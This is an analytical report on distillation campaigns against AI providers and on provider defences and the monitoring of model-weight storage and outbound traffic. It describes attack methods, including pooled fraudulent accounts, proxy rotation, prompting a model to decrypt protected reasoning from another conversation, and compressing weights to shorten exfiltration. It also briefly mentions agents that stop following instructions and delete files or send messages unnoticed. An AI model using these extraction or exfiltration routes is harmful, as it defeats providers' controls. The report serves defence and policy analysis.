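Linking accounts is still very useful as a first step before testing query text. Khilar found that the text tests work poorly when the attacker controls only a tiny share of the accounts. Suppose an attacker has 50 accounts among many thousands, and shared cards and metadata single out a group of 60 that includes all 50. If all 60 are about equally active, the attacker sends five-sixths of the group's queries, which gives the MMD test about 70% of its full signal. The provider would have to compare the group with similar groups of customers, since people who share a proxy may also share a language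 and a profession. It would also have to adjust for the number of groups it tests, since each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting abilities from its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

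| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Published grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
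| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. Anthropic inferred that someone was balancing the load across them to get more answers, keep the supply reliable and avoid detection. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types on several access routes, which made it harder to see that they were coordinated. In one case, which Anthropic did not tie to a named laboratory, a single proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

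Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day, but a large set of accounts switching together suggests that one operator chooses the model for all of them.

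Across the three campaigns, the average was modest:

$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000\text{ exchanges}}{24{,}000\text{ accounts}}\approx670\text{ exchanges per account}.$$

If the campaigns lasted three months, the average account would have sent about seven requests a day, though Anthropic did not publish how long they lasted. A programmer can send more than that in an afternoon. Moonshot's accounts must have been much busier than average, since even if there were 999 of them, each would have had to send about 3,400 requests. A limit on each account might have caught some of Moonshot's accounts but missed most of the others.

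Uren describes a later case in which Anthropic, in a letter to US lawmakers, accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of using more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A daily limit of ten per account would have annoyed many legitimate customers, and the attacker could have got round it by using 64,000 accounts. Per-account limits therefore make such an attack more expensive but don't prevent it.

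Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, which it based on network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the matches. A match with an employee's profile shows only who probably sent the requests. Showing that the employer ordered the campaign or trained a model on the answers takes further evidence. The MiniMax case is stronger in this respect, because the timing of the requests fitted the development of a particular product.

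Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most. By October it had added other defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these other defences cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

### OpenAI's disclosure of September 2026

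On 30 September 2026, OpenAI described a campaign with a more unusual method. The attackers wanted the model's protected reasoning, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as the model's internal record for working through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from users, but customers' software can receive an encrypted copy to send back with a later request. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the attackers copied the encrypted text from one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it out. They did not break the encryption themselves or access any database.

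The earliest activity OpenAI observed was slight and dated from the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 4,000 users send 16,000 prompts that fitted the extraction pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

On the two days in late July, users sent an average of four such prompts each, too few for any workable request limit to stop. Ordinary customers have little reason to ask a model to decrypt reasoning from another conversation, so once OpenAI knew what to look for, the campaign was easier to recognise than one based on school maths or data analysis.

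OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot AI were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all the activity was related. The 15,000 users are therefore not a count of Moonshot's accounts. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for naming Moonshot, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". Anthropic at least described the kinds of evidence it had used.

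Besides banning the accounts, OpenAI tightened its controls on sign-up and infrastructure, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw that let users decrypt text from another conversation. It also shared information with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, because other companies' models had the same weakness. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August, after the bans. OpenAI may have banned the accounts before it had completely fixed the flaw, though the published dates are not enough to confirm this.

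OpenAI has since described much larger bans. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战*, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that it bans whole networks of linked accounts, from several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Removing a network at once gives the operator less time to move its work to the remaining accounts. It also makes errors more harmful, because a single false link between accounts can get many people banned.

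### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They believe the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and they claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

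According to the agencies, the companies send requests through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and aggregators, which offer many models through one connection and automatically obscure information about the user. They also use transfer stations and buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. If a provider blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another. They test the quality of the answers to detect when a provider has started to degrade them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds details from the advisory, including StepFun's pools of employee accounts, which spread sessions evenly among subscriptions, and groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details.

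To detect this activity, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three measurements in particular:

- **The subscription-to-usage ratio** compares what an account pays for with what it uses. If a plan allows 1,000 requests a day and most subscribers send about 50, an account that sends 950 every day may be serving a whole team.
- **Immediate maximum use by a new account** is suspicious because most people start slowly. An account that reaches its limit within an hour of registration may have joined a pool that was already running.
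- **Enterprise-scale throughput** is a volume of traffic that would suit a company's software but comes from what is supposedly one person's subscription.

Each measurement has innocent explanations. A programmer may leave a coding agent running all night, and a company that moves an existing product to a new provider will use its account heavily from the first day. The measurements also work best on accounts that attackers use heavily. They would probably have missed the users in OpenAI's case, who sent four prompts each, and might well have missed Alibaba's alleged accounts, with 26 exchanges a day. To detect campaigns with so little activity per account, a provider needs to find links between accounts, so the agencies also recommend correlating activity across providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. Their other main recommendation is to alter the answers that suspected distillers receive.

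The advisory's chronology contains a serious mistake. The agencies claim that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 by distilling American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the agencies' list of distilled models includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (both August 2025), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). These five models came out too late to supply training data for the original V3 or R1.

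The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August. That could explain the earlier entries, but the passage cannot be right as written, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after the agencies' end date of mid-2025. The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a source for M2, which MiniMax released about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to download and run, so nobody needed a fraudulent account to collect its answers.

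These errors do not clear DeepSeek, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also on the list and were available before V3. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites other evidence, including that Microsoft's security researchers observed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers for distillation and had used disguised third-party routers to get around its restrictions. The errors do suggest that someone compiled the advisory's lists of models carelessly, so its other details deserve less trust.

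### Replies and doubts

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' accusations on 9 September. Johnson asked Moonshot AI to comment on OpenAI's claims, but the article includes no reply.

SecureWorld observes that the agencies present no direct proof of state direction, and that their claim of likely government awareness is an inference. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring distilled data, but give no estimate of their own.

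Establishing how much the copying helped is even harder. Just Security argues for sanctions but accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a campaign transfers. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of another model's answers would make up less than 0.1% of that. Volume is a poor guide to their effect, because a small set of good examples can matter a great deal late in training. But account records can't show that distillation was the core of a company's strategy. Showing that would require evidence from inside the company, such as its training data or comparisons of models trained with and without the copied answers.

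Other critics question the accusers' motives. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, which it attributes to American unease about Chinese progress and especially about open-source models. The accusing companies do have an interest in such controls. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for restricting chip exports to China, which would hold back its competitors.

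The companies also face a charge of hypocrisy. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* treats it as ironic that these two companies complain about data theft, and Just Security acknowledges that American laboratories trained their own models on data scraped from the internet. The charge affects how much sympathy the companies deserve and perhaps what the law should be, but it has little bearing on whether the accounts were fraudulent or who ran them. On those questions, the main weakness of the case is that so little of the evidence is public.

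### What sharing indicators adds

No single company can see all of a campaign that uses several developers and platforms.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, on its own API | Prompts, accounts, payment details, network addresses | A reseller's customers, and accounts with other companies |
| Cloud platform that sells the model | Its customers' billing details and requests | The same customers' activity elsewhere |
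| Reseller or aggregator | Its customers and all the models they use through it | Traffic through other resellers |

A reseller is often best placed to recognise a distiller, because it knows which customer sent each request before its proxy mixes them. But it has little reason to report one, since it earns money from the traffic and may be selling the logs itself.

Suppose an operator pays for twelve accounts with one card and opens two at each of six companies. Each company sees two accounts on one card, as a married couple might have. If the companies share their records, they find all twelve, and if every account reached its limit on the first day, an innocent explanation becomes unlikely. Sharing can also help identify who is behind the accounts. A company that has traced a network address to a laboratory can warn another that has seen only anonymous traffic from that address.

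According to a Claw Times summary, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with cloud providers and the authorities. Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the White House had promised in April to give AI companies intelligence about the campaigns and their tactics.

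The exchange remains limited, partly because the companies compete and are unsure what antitrust rules allow them to share, as The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft* explains. SecureWorld notes that the joint advisory calls for more sharing but does not specify who should organise it or what legal protection participants would have.

Indicators also go out of date. Attackers replace banned accounts within hours, according to Just Security, so a list of account names is soon useless. A prompt template or a way of paying for accounts probably lasts longer, because changing it means changing the whole operation. An address that belongs to a popular proxy may last longest, but it is also the most dangerous to share. If one company circulates it as evidence of distillation and the others block it automatically, legitimate users of the proxy, such as students and translators,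 lose access to every major model at once.

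## What providers do when they suspect extraction

An alarm about extraction is rarely proof, so a provider needs responses that it can afford to use on some innocent customers. An identity check costs an honest customer a few minutes, whereas a ban can stop their business. Suppose $p$ is the chance that a suspect really is an attacker, $B$ is the benefit of the response if so, and $C$ is the harm it does to an innocent customer. The response is worthwhile if

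$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

In the earlier example of a busy service, nine of 39 alarms were real, so $p$ was about 23%. If an unnecessary identity check does a tenth as much harm as a justified one does good, the threshold is 9%, so the provider should check every suspect. If a wrongful ban does as much harm as a justified ban does good, the threshold is 50%, so the provider needs more evidence before it bans anyone.

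### Identity checks and tighter limits

Resellers already forge documents and recruit people to pass identity checks, so a check mostly makes each account more expensive. If passing a check costs an attacker $10, the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February would cost an extra $240,000. That is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. But the attacker pays again for every replacement account, so checks matter more when providers ban accounts quickly.

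Most honest customers lose only some time and privacy when a provider checks them. A few have no document that the provider accepts, so they fail the check, which is as bad for them as a ban.

Tighter limits on how many answers an account can collect force an attacker to use more accounts or take longer. To gather ten million answers in 30 days, an attacker needs 334 accounts at 1,000 answers a day each, or 3,334 accounts at 100 a day. The attacker could accept a slower campaign, but Diao and colleagues point out that a rival developer usually wants the data quickly because it is trying to catch up. A low limit can also stop an honest customer's coding agent halfway through a job, but the provider can easily fix this by raising the limit once the customer explains what the agent is doing.

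### Blocking a request

A provider can also screen each request as it arrives and refuse suspicious ones. In its October 2026 report on distillation, Anthropic describes two-stage classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories) that wrongly flag less than 0.1% of harmless traffic. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that the company considers the system about as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons.

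In a typical two-stage design, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. If the first stage flags 2% of harmless requests and the second wrongly blocks 4% of those, the combined false positive rate is $0.02\times0.04=0.08\%$, and the second classifier examines only a small part of the traffic. The drawback is that the system blocks an attack only if both stages flag it. If the first catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of what it receives, the system catches 85.5%.

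Even a rate of 0.1% affects many people at this scale. If a service handles 100 million harmless requests a day, the number of wrongly blocked requests is

$$0.001\times100{,}000{,}000=100{,}000.$$

Someone who asks one question a day would be falsely blocked about once in three years. If the errors were independent, a coding agent that sends 200 requests per task would be falsely blocked at least once in about 18% of its tasks. In practice, the errors probably cluster, so a teacher who keeps asking for worked reasoning may trigger the classifier every week, while most customers never do.

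Anthropic also charges for blocked requests, so failed attempts cost the attacker money. OpenAI's figures suggest how much this could matter. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that attackers in an internal test, who tried to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts, succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker would therefore need about 500 attempts per success against GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with about two against GPT-6 Astra. At five cents an attempt, each success would cost $25 instead of nine cents, provided that the attacker pays for failures too. Customers who are blocked by mistake also pay for an answer they never receive.

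The success rate of attempts to extract a model's reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attacking models, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (2026) in *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, attributes its protection to model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. The safeguards include classifiers that check tool calls, the instructions a model sends to outside programs such as search engines. The customer's software handles these instructions, so a model could otherwise leak its reasoning through them.

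Some blocks cover a whole subject. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, cite a case where Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions reportedly stopped a rival from copying its ability in that subject. They consider the refusal sensible because the subject is so dangerous, even though security professionals also lose the model's help. A similar block would make little sense for mathematics, since a researcher and a distiller may both ask for the same proof, and removing steps from it harms both.

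### Withholding or summarising reasoning

Models such as Claude and GPT reason at length before they answer. This reasoning is valuable training material because a student model can learn from it how to reach an answer. Providers therefore hide the full text and give customers a summary or nothing.

To estimate what this protects, Anthropic compared students trained on full reasoning with students trained on summaries, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Students trained on full reasoning solved 80.4% and those trained on summaries solved 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems. The share of the possible gain lost by training on summaries depends on the student's score before training. It would be 83% for a student that started at 70%, but only 28% for one that started at 50%.

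Hiding the text is not enough, because the customer's software still holds the encrypted copy that the model needs to continue a task. In August 2026, researchers showed that outsiders could recover protected reasoning through the providers' own interfaces (Willison, 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*). By the time Javaheri and colleagues ran their experiments, Google had fixed the weakness in its Gemini models, but a variant of the attack still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

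Anthropic now limits how customers can reuse this reasoning and edit the conversation around it. Its notice to developers explains that, for affected accounts, the API returns an error if anyone has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before an encrypted block. The developer can choose to drop the block instead, and the request then goes through without that part of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's API drops the reasoning automatically when someone edits an earlier message.

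These limits stop an attacker from placing old reasoning in a new conversation designed to make the model reveal it. They also affect honest developers whose software shortens long conversations or adds a tool halfway through a task. A developer who gets an error can see what went wrong. If the provider drops the old reasoning automatically instead, the software keeps running, but the model may repeat work or lose its reasons for rejecting an earlier plan.

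According to Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking*, the API can also leave out a reasoning block if the account that produced it is no longer in good standing and a different account sends it back. The request still succeeds, but the model answers without that reasoning. An attacker who stockpiles encrypted blocks therefore risks being unable to use them if Anthropic bans the accounts that produced them. A wrongly banned company that moves its work to another account may also lose its models' earlier reasoning.

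Anthropic also bills customers for reasoning at the price of ordinary output, even when it does not return the reasoning. When it returns a summary, it charges for the full reasoning, so Anthropic's *확장된 사고를 통한 구축* warns that the number of tokens billed does not match the number the customer can see.

O'Shei objects more strongly to the loss of oversight. A model's reasoning is not always a reliable record of what it is doing, but in his view it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. If a customer cannot read the reasoning, the agent may delete files or send messages before anyone notices. A summary may show the problem, but only if it includes the relevant step.

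### Whether summaries still protect after further training

Javaheri and colleagues argue that these defences look stronger than they are because developers and academics usually test student models straight after distillation. A serious attacker would probably continue training the student with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

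If a student model never solves a type of problem, reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce. Suppose copied reasoning raises the student's success rate from zero to one attempt in a hundred. The student still looks weak in a test that allows one attempt, but reinforcement learning can turn that occasional success into a reliable skill. The copied reasoning only has to produce those first successes, so a rough version may work almost as well as the original.

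The experiments support this explanation. Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on mathematical reasoning obtained from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, those trained with the help of summaries performed about as well as those trained on the full reasoning. The same happened with an open model whose full reasoning was available for comparison.

OpenAI's results suggest the opposite. It trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, and after light reinforcement learning, those that had received exact reasoning still did better than those that had received summaries. The two findings may be compatible, since OpenAI used different tasks and longer reinforcement learning might have closed the gap. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics and had too little computing power to use reinforcement learning on models with more than three billion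 weights. Summaries probably make copying more expensive, but a laboratory with enough hardware for further training can recover at least part of what they remove.

### Secretly altered answers

A provider can also answer a suspected distiller with text that is less useful for training. In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the agencies want providers to do this without telling the user.

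The argument for altering answers secretly is that an attacker who is refused or banned knows to switch accounts. An attacker who doesn't notice the alteration keeps paying for bad data and may train a model on it. If the altered answers are hard to identify, the attacker also has to doubt the good answers collected from other accounts.

An honest customer has the same difficulty. Suppose a provider mistakes the clinic from the earlier example for a distiller because it sends thousands of similar requests to summarise patients' notes. If the provider blocks the requests, the clinic complains or uses another service. If the provider makes the summaries slightly worse, the clinic does not know there is a decision to appeal, and a doctor may rely on a summary that leaves out an allergy. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 100,000 visible refusals a day in the example above would become altered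 answers.

The intended targets may also detect secretly altered answers, because they check the quality of what they receive. A large laboratory can send test questions with known answers through every account and drop any account whose scores fall. A clinic or a small software company is much less likely to test its supplier this way, so the customers who don't notice the alteration may mostly be ones the provider never meant to target.

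The agencies' confidence threshold therefore matters a great deal. Hsiao describes the recommendation as applying to malicious requests identified with high confidence, but the advisory's summary refers only to "suspected" attempts. A provider that is highly confident could usually justify a ban. Covert alteration is most tempting when the evidence is too weak for a ban, but then more of the people affected are innocent.

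Altering answers may also fail for a technical reason, which is that a student model trained on them can recover with further training. Antidistillation sampling, a well-known method of altering answers, changes the original model's choice of words so that a student learns less from them. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at three strengths, which lowered the original model's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Students trained on the altered answers did worse at first. After reinforcement learning, those trained at the two lower strengths had almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered answers. The highest strength had a lasting effect, but mainly because the answers were so bad. Even the 10% loss would probably be too large for a commercial service.

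Other researchers are trying to improve the trade-off. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, account for the risk of detection when designing changes to reasoning. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrite reasoning to make it less useful for training and to add a watermark, a hidden pattern that the provider can later verify. A watermark could provide evidence of copying, which account records often lack, but it doesn't prevent copying.

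### Lossless anti-distillation sampling

Diao and colleagues try to avoid harming honest customers altogether. Their method applies to every account, so the provider does not have to decide which ones are suspicious. Its name is similar to antidistillation sampling, but unlike that method, it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Diao and colleagues call the defence lossless, meaning that an account is as likely to receive any given answer as it would be without the defence, and that repeated answers to that account are independent of one another. A customer who asks for ten poems still gets ten different poems of the usual quality.

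The method controls the seed, a number that determines the random choices a model makes as it writes. Normally, each request gets a fresh seed. Here, the provider sorts queries by meaning into groups called buckets and counts how many queries each account has sent to each bucket. If a query falls into bucket $i$ and is the account's $n$th query there, a secret function chooses the seed:

$$s=\mathrm{SG}(i,n).$$

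Suppose bucket 12 contains questions about adding fractions. Account A's first question in the bucket gets the seed for $(12,1)$ and its second gets the seed for $(12,2)$, so A's answers are independent. Account B's first question also gets the seed for $(12,1)$. If A and B ask the same first question, they receive the same answer, so an attacker who controls both accounts pays for two queries but gets only one training example.

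In the simplest case, where every account sends the same queries, linked seeds give an attacker with $K$ accounts and $T$ requests per account only $T$ distinct answers instead of $KT$. A standard result in learning theory puts an upper bound on the gap between a student's error on its training data and its error on new data. This bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$ under ordinary sampling but only $1/\sqrt{T}$ with linked seeds, so it is ten times as large for an attacker with 100 accounts.

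In the main language tests, a large open model answered ten versions of each question, and smaller models trained on the answers. To simulate imperfect sorting, Diao and colleagues used the same seed for questions in the same bucket only 70% of the time.

| Test | Student | Before training | After ordinary sampling | After linked sampling | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
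| GSM8K, school maths | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH, harder maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH, harder maths | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval, programming | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

The students kept between 56% and 81% of their gains, so the defence made copying less effective but did not prevent it. The paper's text gives a larger reduction on GSM8K, but the scores in its table support the figures above.

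In a test with image models, the results depended heavily on the strength of the link. The test simulated 50 accounts that each sent 20,000 requests and measured how far the student's pictures differed from real ones, with lower scores being better. The score was 8.5 with ordinary sampling and 29.8 with perfect sorting and fully shared randomness. With both settings at 70%, it was only 9.2, an increase that would do little to hinder an attacker.

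The language tests also suit the defence unusually well. The attacker asks every question in ten versions, and there are roughly as many buckets as original questions, so a bucket mostly holds versions of one question. An attacker who asked 75,000 different questions once each would probably lose much less, since different questions produce different answers even with the same seed. Diao and colleagues accept that the method weakens when queries cover many subjects. Their theoretical guarantee is useful only if the attacker's accounts far outnumber the buckets the queries reach.

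An attacker could also send all similar questions through one account, where the answers stay independent. Diao and colleagues consider the secret buckets very difficult to discover, but sorting questions by topic might achieve much of the same effect. Sorting them this way would bring each account closer to its request limit, so linked seeds and tight limits work better together than separately.

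The main harm to honest users comes from the assumption that each has a single account. A university that tests a model through many accounts would receive less varied answers and could draw wrong conclusions about the model. Diao and colleagues recommend approved access without linked seeds for such cases. The definition of lossless also does not cover comparisons between customers. If two pupils ask for an essay in the same words, and it is the first query in that bucket for both, full linking gives them identical essays. Each essay is as good as usual, but their teacher may suspect one copied the other.

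### Banning accounts

When a provider bans an account, the attacker loses the account, any unused credit and whatever they spent on passing identity checks. Because attackers can replace accounts within hours, a ban's effect depends mainly on how quickly the provider imposes it. An account that sends 50 requests an hour collects 36,000 answers in 30 days but only 300 in six hours. If each account is banned after six hours instead of 30 days, the attacker needs 120 times as many accounts to collect the same amount of data.

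Anthropic says it now bans accounts within hours of detecting distillation, and by October it had banned tens of thousands. Attackers therefore have to keep paying for new accounts instead of paying once. A mistaken ban can also stop a legitimate customer's product from working in the middle of the day, leaving no time to arrange another supplier.

Acting quickly also leaves less time for a person to check the evidence. A provider could block new requests immediately and close the account only after a review, which would stop the data collection just as quickly. Appeals help honest customers, but an operator who forged documents to open an account can forge them again to recover it. The provider therefore has to decide appeals on evidence that is harder to fake, such as a working product or a long payment history.

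### What the 90 to 99% reduction measures

Anthropic reports that distillers now extract 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the number is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The figure compares real traffic before and after the change, and Anthropic calls the evidence early.

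The figure can include only campaigns that Anthropic has recognised. Suppose distillers extracted 100 million tokens a day before the change and Anthropic detected all of it. If known campaigns now extract one million and unnoticed campaigns extract another nine million, the measured reduction is 99% but the true reduction is 90%. Hidden campaigns are more likely after a change in defences, because the remaining operators are those who have adapted.

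Attackers may also have moved to other models, since a laboratory that finds Claude too expensive can collect answers from a competing model. Anthropic would then record a large reduction even if total distillation across the industry stayed the same. OpenAI's test avoids this problem because it measures how often a set of attacks succeeds, regardless of who is using the service, but it covers only the attacks OpenAI tried.

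A 99% fall in reasoning tokens also does not mean a 99% fall in copied ability, because final answers and summaries remain available and, if Javaheri and colleagues are right, further training can make up for much of the missing reasoning. A more direct test would be to give an outside team a fixed budget to collect whatever it could from the defended model. The team would train one student model on the collected data and with reinforcement learning, train another with reinforcement learning alone, and compare the two.

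## Monitoring access to stored weights and outbound traffic

Stealing a model's weights does not require the thousands of accounts that a distillation campaign uses. The people and programs best placed to steal them are inside the deployment: engineers, administrators, the serving software, and any intruder who has taken control of one of these. Providers watch for theft at the storage that holds the weights and at the network connections through which a copy would leave.

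### Normal and abnormal reads

Reads of stored weights are much more regular than customers' prompts. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that serving software loads the weights into GPU memory when a service starts and keeps them there, unchanged, until it stops. In the running example, the company's server reads the 400-gigabyte model when it restarts or receives a new version, and may then answer millions of requests without reading the files again.

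An access log should record who read which file, when, from which machine and how much. The provider can then compare each read with its deployment records, as in this invented example:

| Time | Identity | Amount read | Matching deployment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:02 | Serving software | 400 GB | Planned update |
| Thursday, 03:14 | Serving software | 400 GB | Restart after a crash |
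| Saturday, 14:40 | Test account | 40 GB | None |
| Sunday, 14:40 | Test account | 40 GB | None |

A crash explains why the Thursday read came at an odd hour. The weekend reads are more worrying, although each covers only a tenth of the model. The test account had never read the weights before, no deployment needs these reads, and ten of them would make a complete copy. A rule that flags only large reads would miss them, so the provider should also add up what each identity reads over several weeks.

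Strict rules are practical here because there are few legitimate reads. If 1,000 servers each restart once a month, they load the weights about 33 times a day in total, and software can match every load with a deployment record. Research is less predictable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning and the study of a model's internals among the tasks that need direct access to weights, and researchers rarely do these on a fixed schedule.

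RAND's report on securing model weights recommends measures at five security levels. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the measures that concern access and copying.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | Logs of all sensitive interactions, weights only on servers, monitoring of copies |
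| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central storage, approval by several people, restricted interfaces, automated anomaly detection |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output rate, hardware protection for logs |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, except for models in production |

The restricted interfaces at level 3 let people use the weights but not copy them. For example, a tool can run a test on the model and give an engineer only the score. RAND also recommends honeypots at this level. A provider could, for instance, store a decoy file that looks like a set of weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open it, so almost any read is suspicious.

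The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Restricted interfaces make this disagreement less important because fewer people need direct access to do their work.

### Why size helps the defender

A log can reveal a theft but does not stop it. A limit on outbound bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave, at least makes the theft slow. If a file has $M$ bytes and the connection carries $R$ bits per second, the transfer takes

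$$T=\frac{8M}{R}\text{ seconds}.$$

Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Limiting the transfer rate doesn't help protect most secrets because they are too small. Ten megabytes of stolen emails, for example, would take only 80 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second.

The limit must still let customers' answers through, but text needs little bandwidth. If the company's server writes 10,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, it needs 0.32 megabits per second. A thief who used all of that bandwidth would need 116 days to send the 400-gigabyte model.

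Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes reducing this traffic further with a second, weaker model whose theft would do little harm. One copy runs beside the sensitive model and another runs outside the protected network. Because both copies make the same predictions, the inner system only has to send corrections. In an optimistic case, this takes 0.1 bits per token. The server would then need to send only 1,000 bits per second, and stealing the sensitive model would take about a century. Redwood Research is very unsure about that figure, and gives a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to break into the building.

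Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a user who receives ten pages of text a day needs 30 kilobytes of outbound data, while one who also receives an image and half an hour of speech needs about 30 megabytes, a thousand times as much. They suggest separating the language model's servers from those that send the finished output to users, so that the provider can tightly limit the data passing between them.

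RAND's experts were sharply divided on output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal service, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

### Compression and split transfers

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights, even if the compressed model barely works, because further training can repair much of the damage. Brown and colleagues reduced a small open model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After retraining on about 0.01% as much data as its developers had used, the model scored 54.9% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. They report 16-fold compression, but their figures give about 14-fold. At 14-fold, the 93-day transfer would take less than a week.

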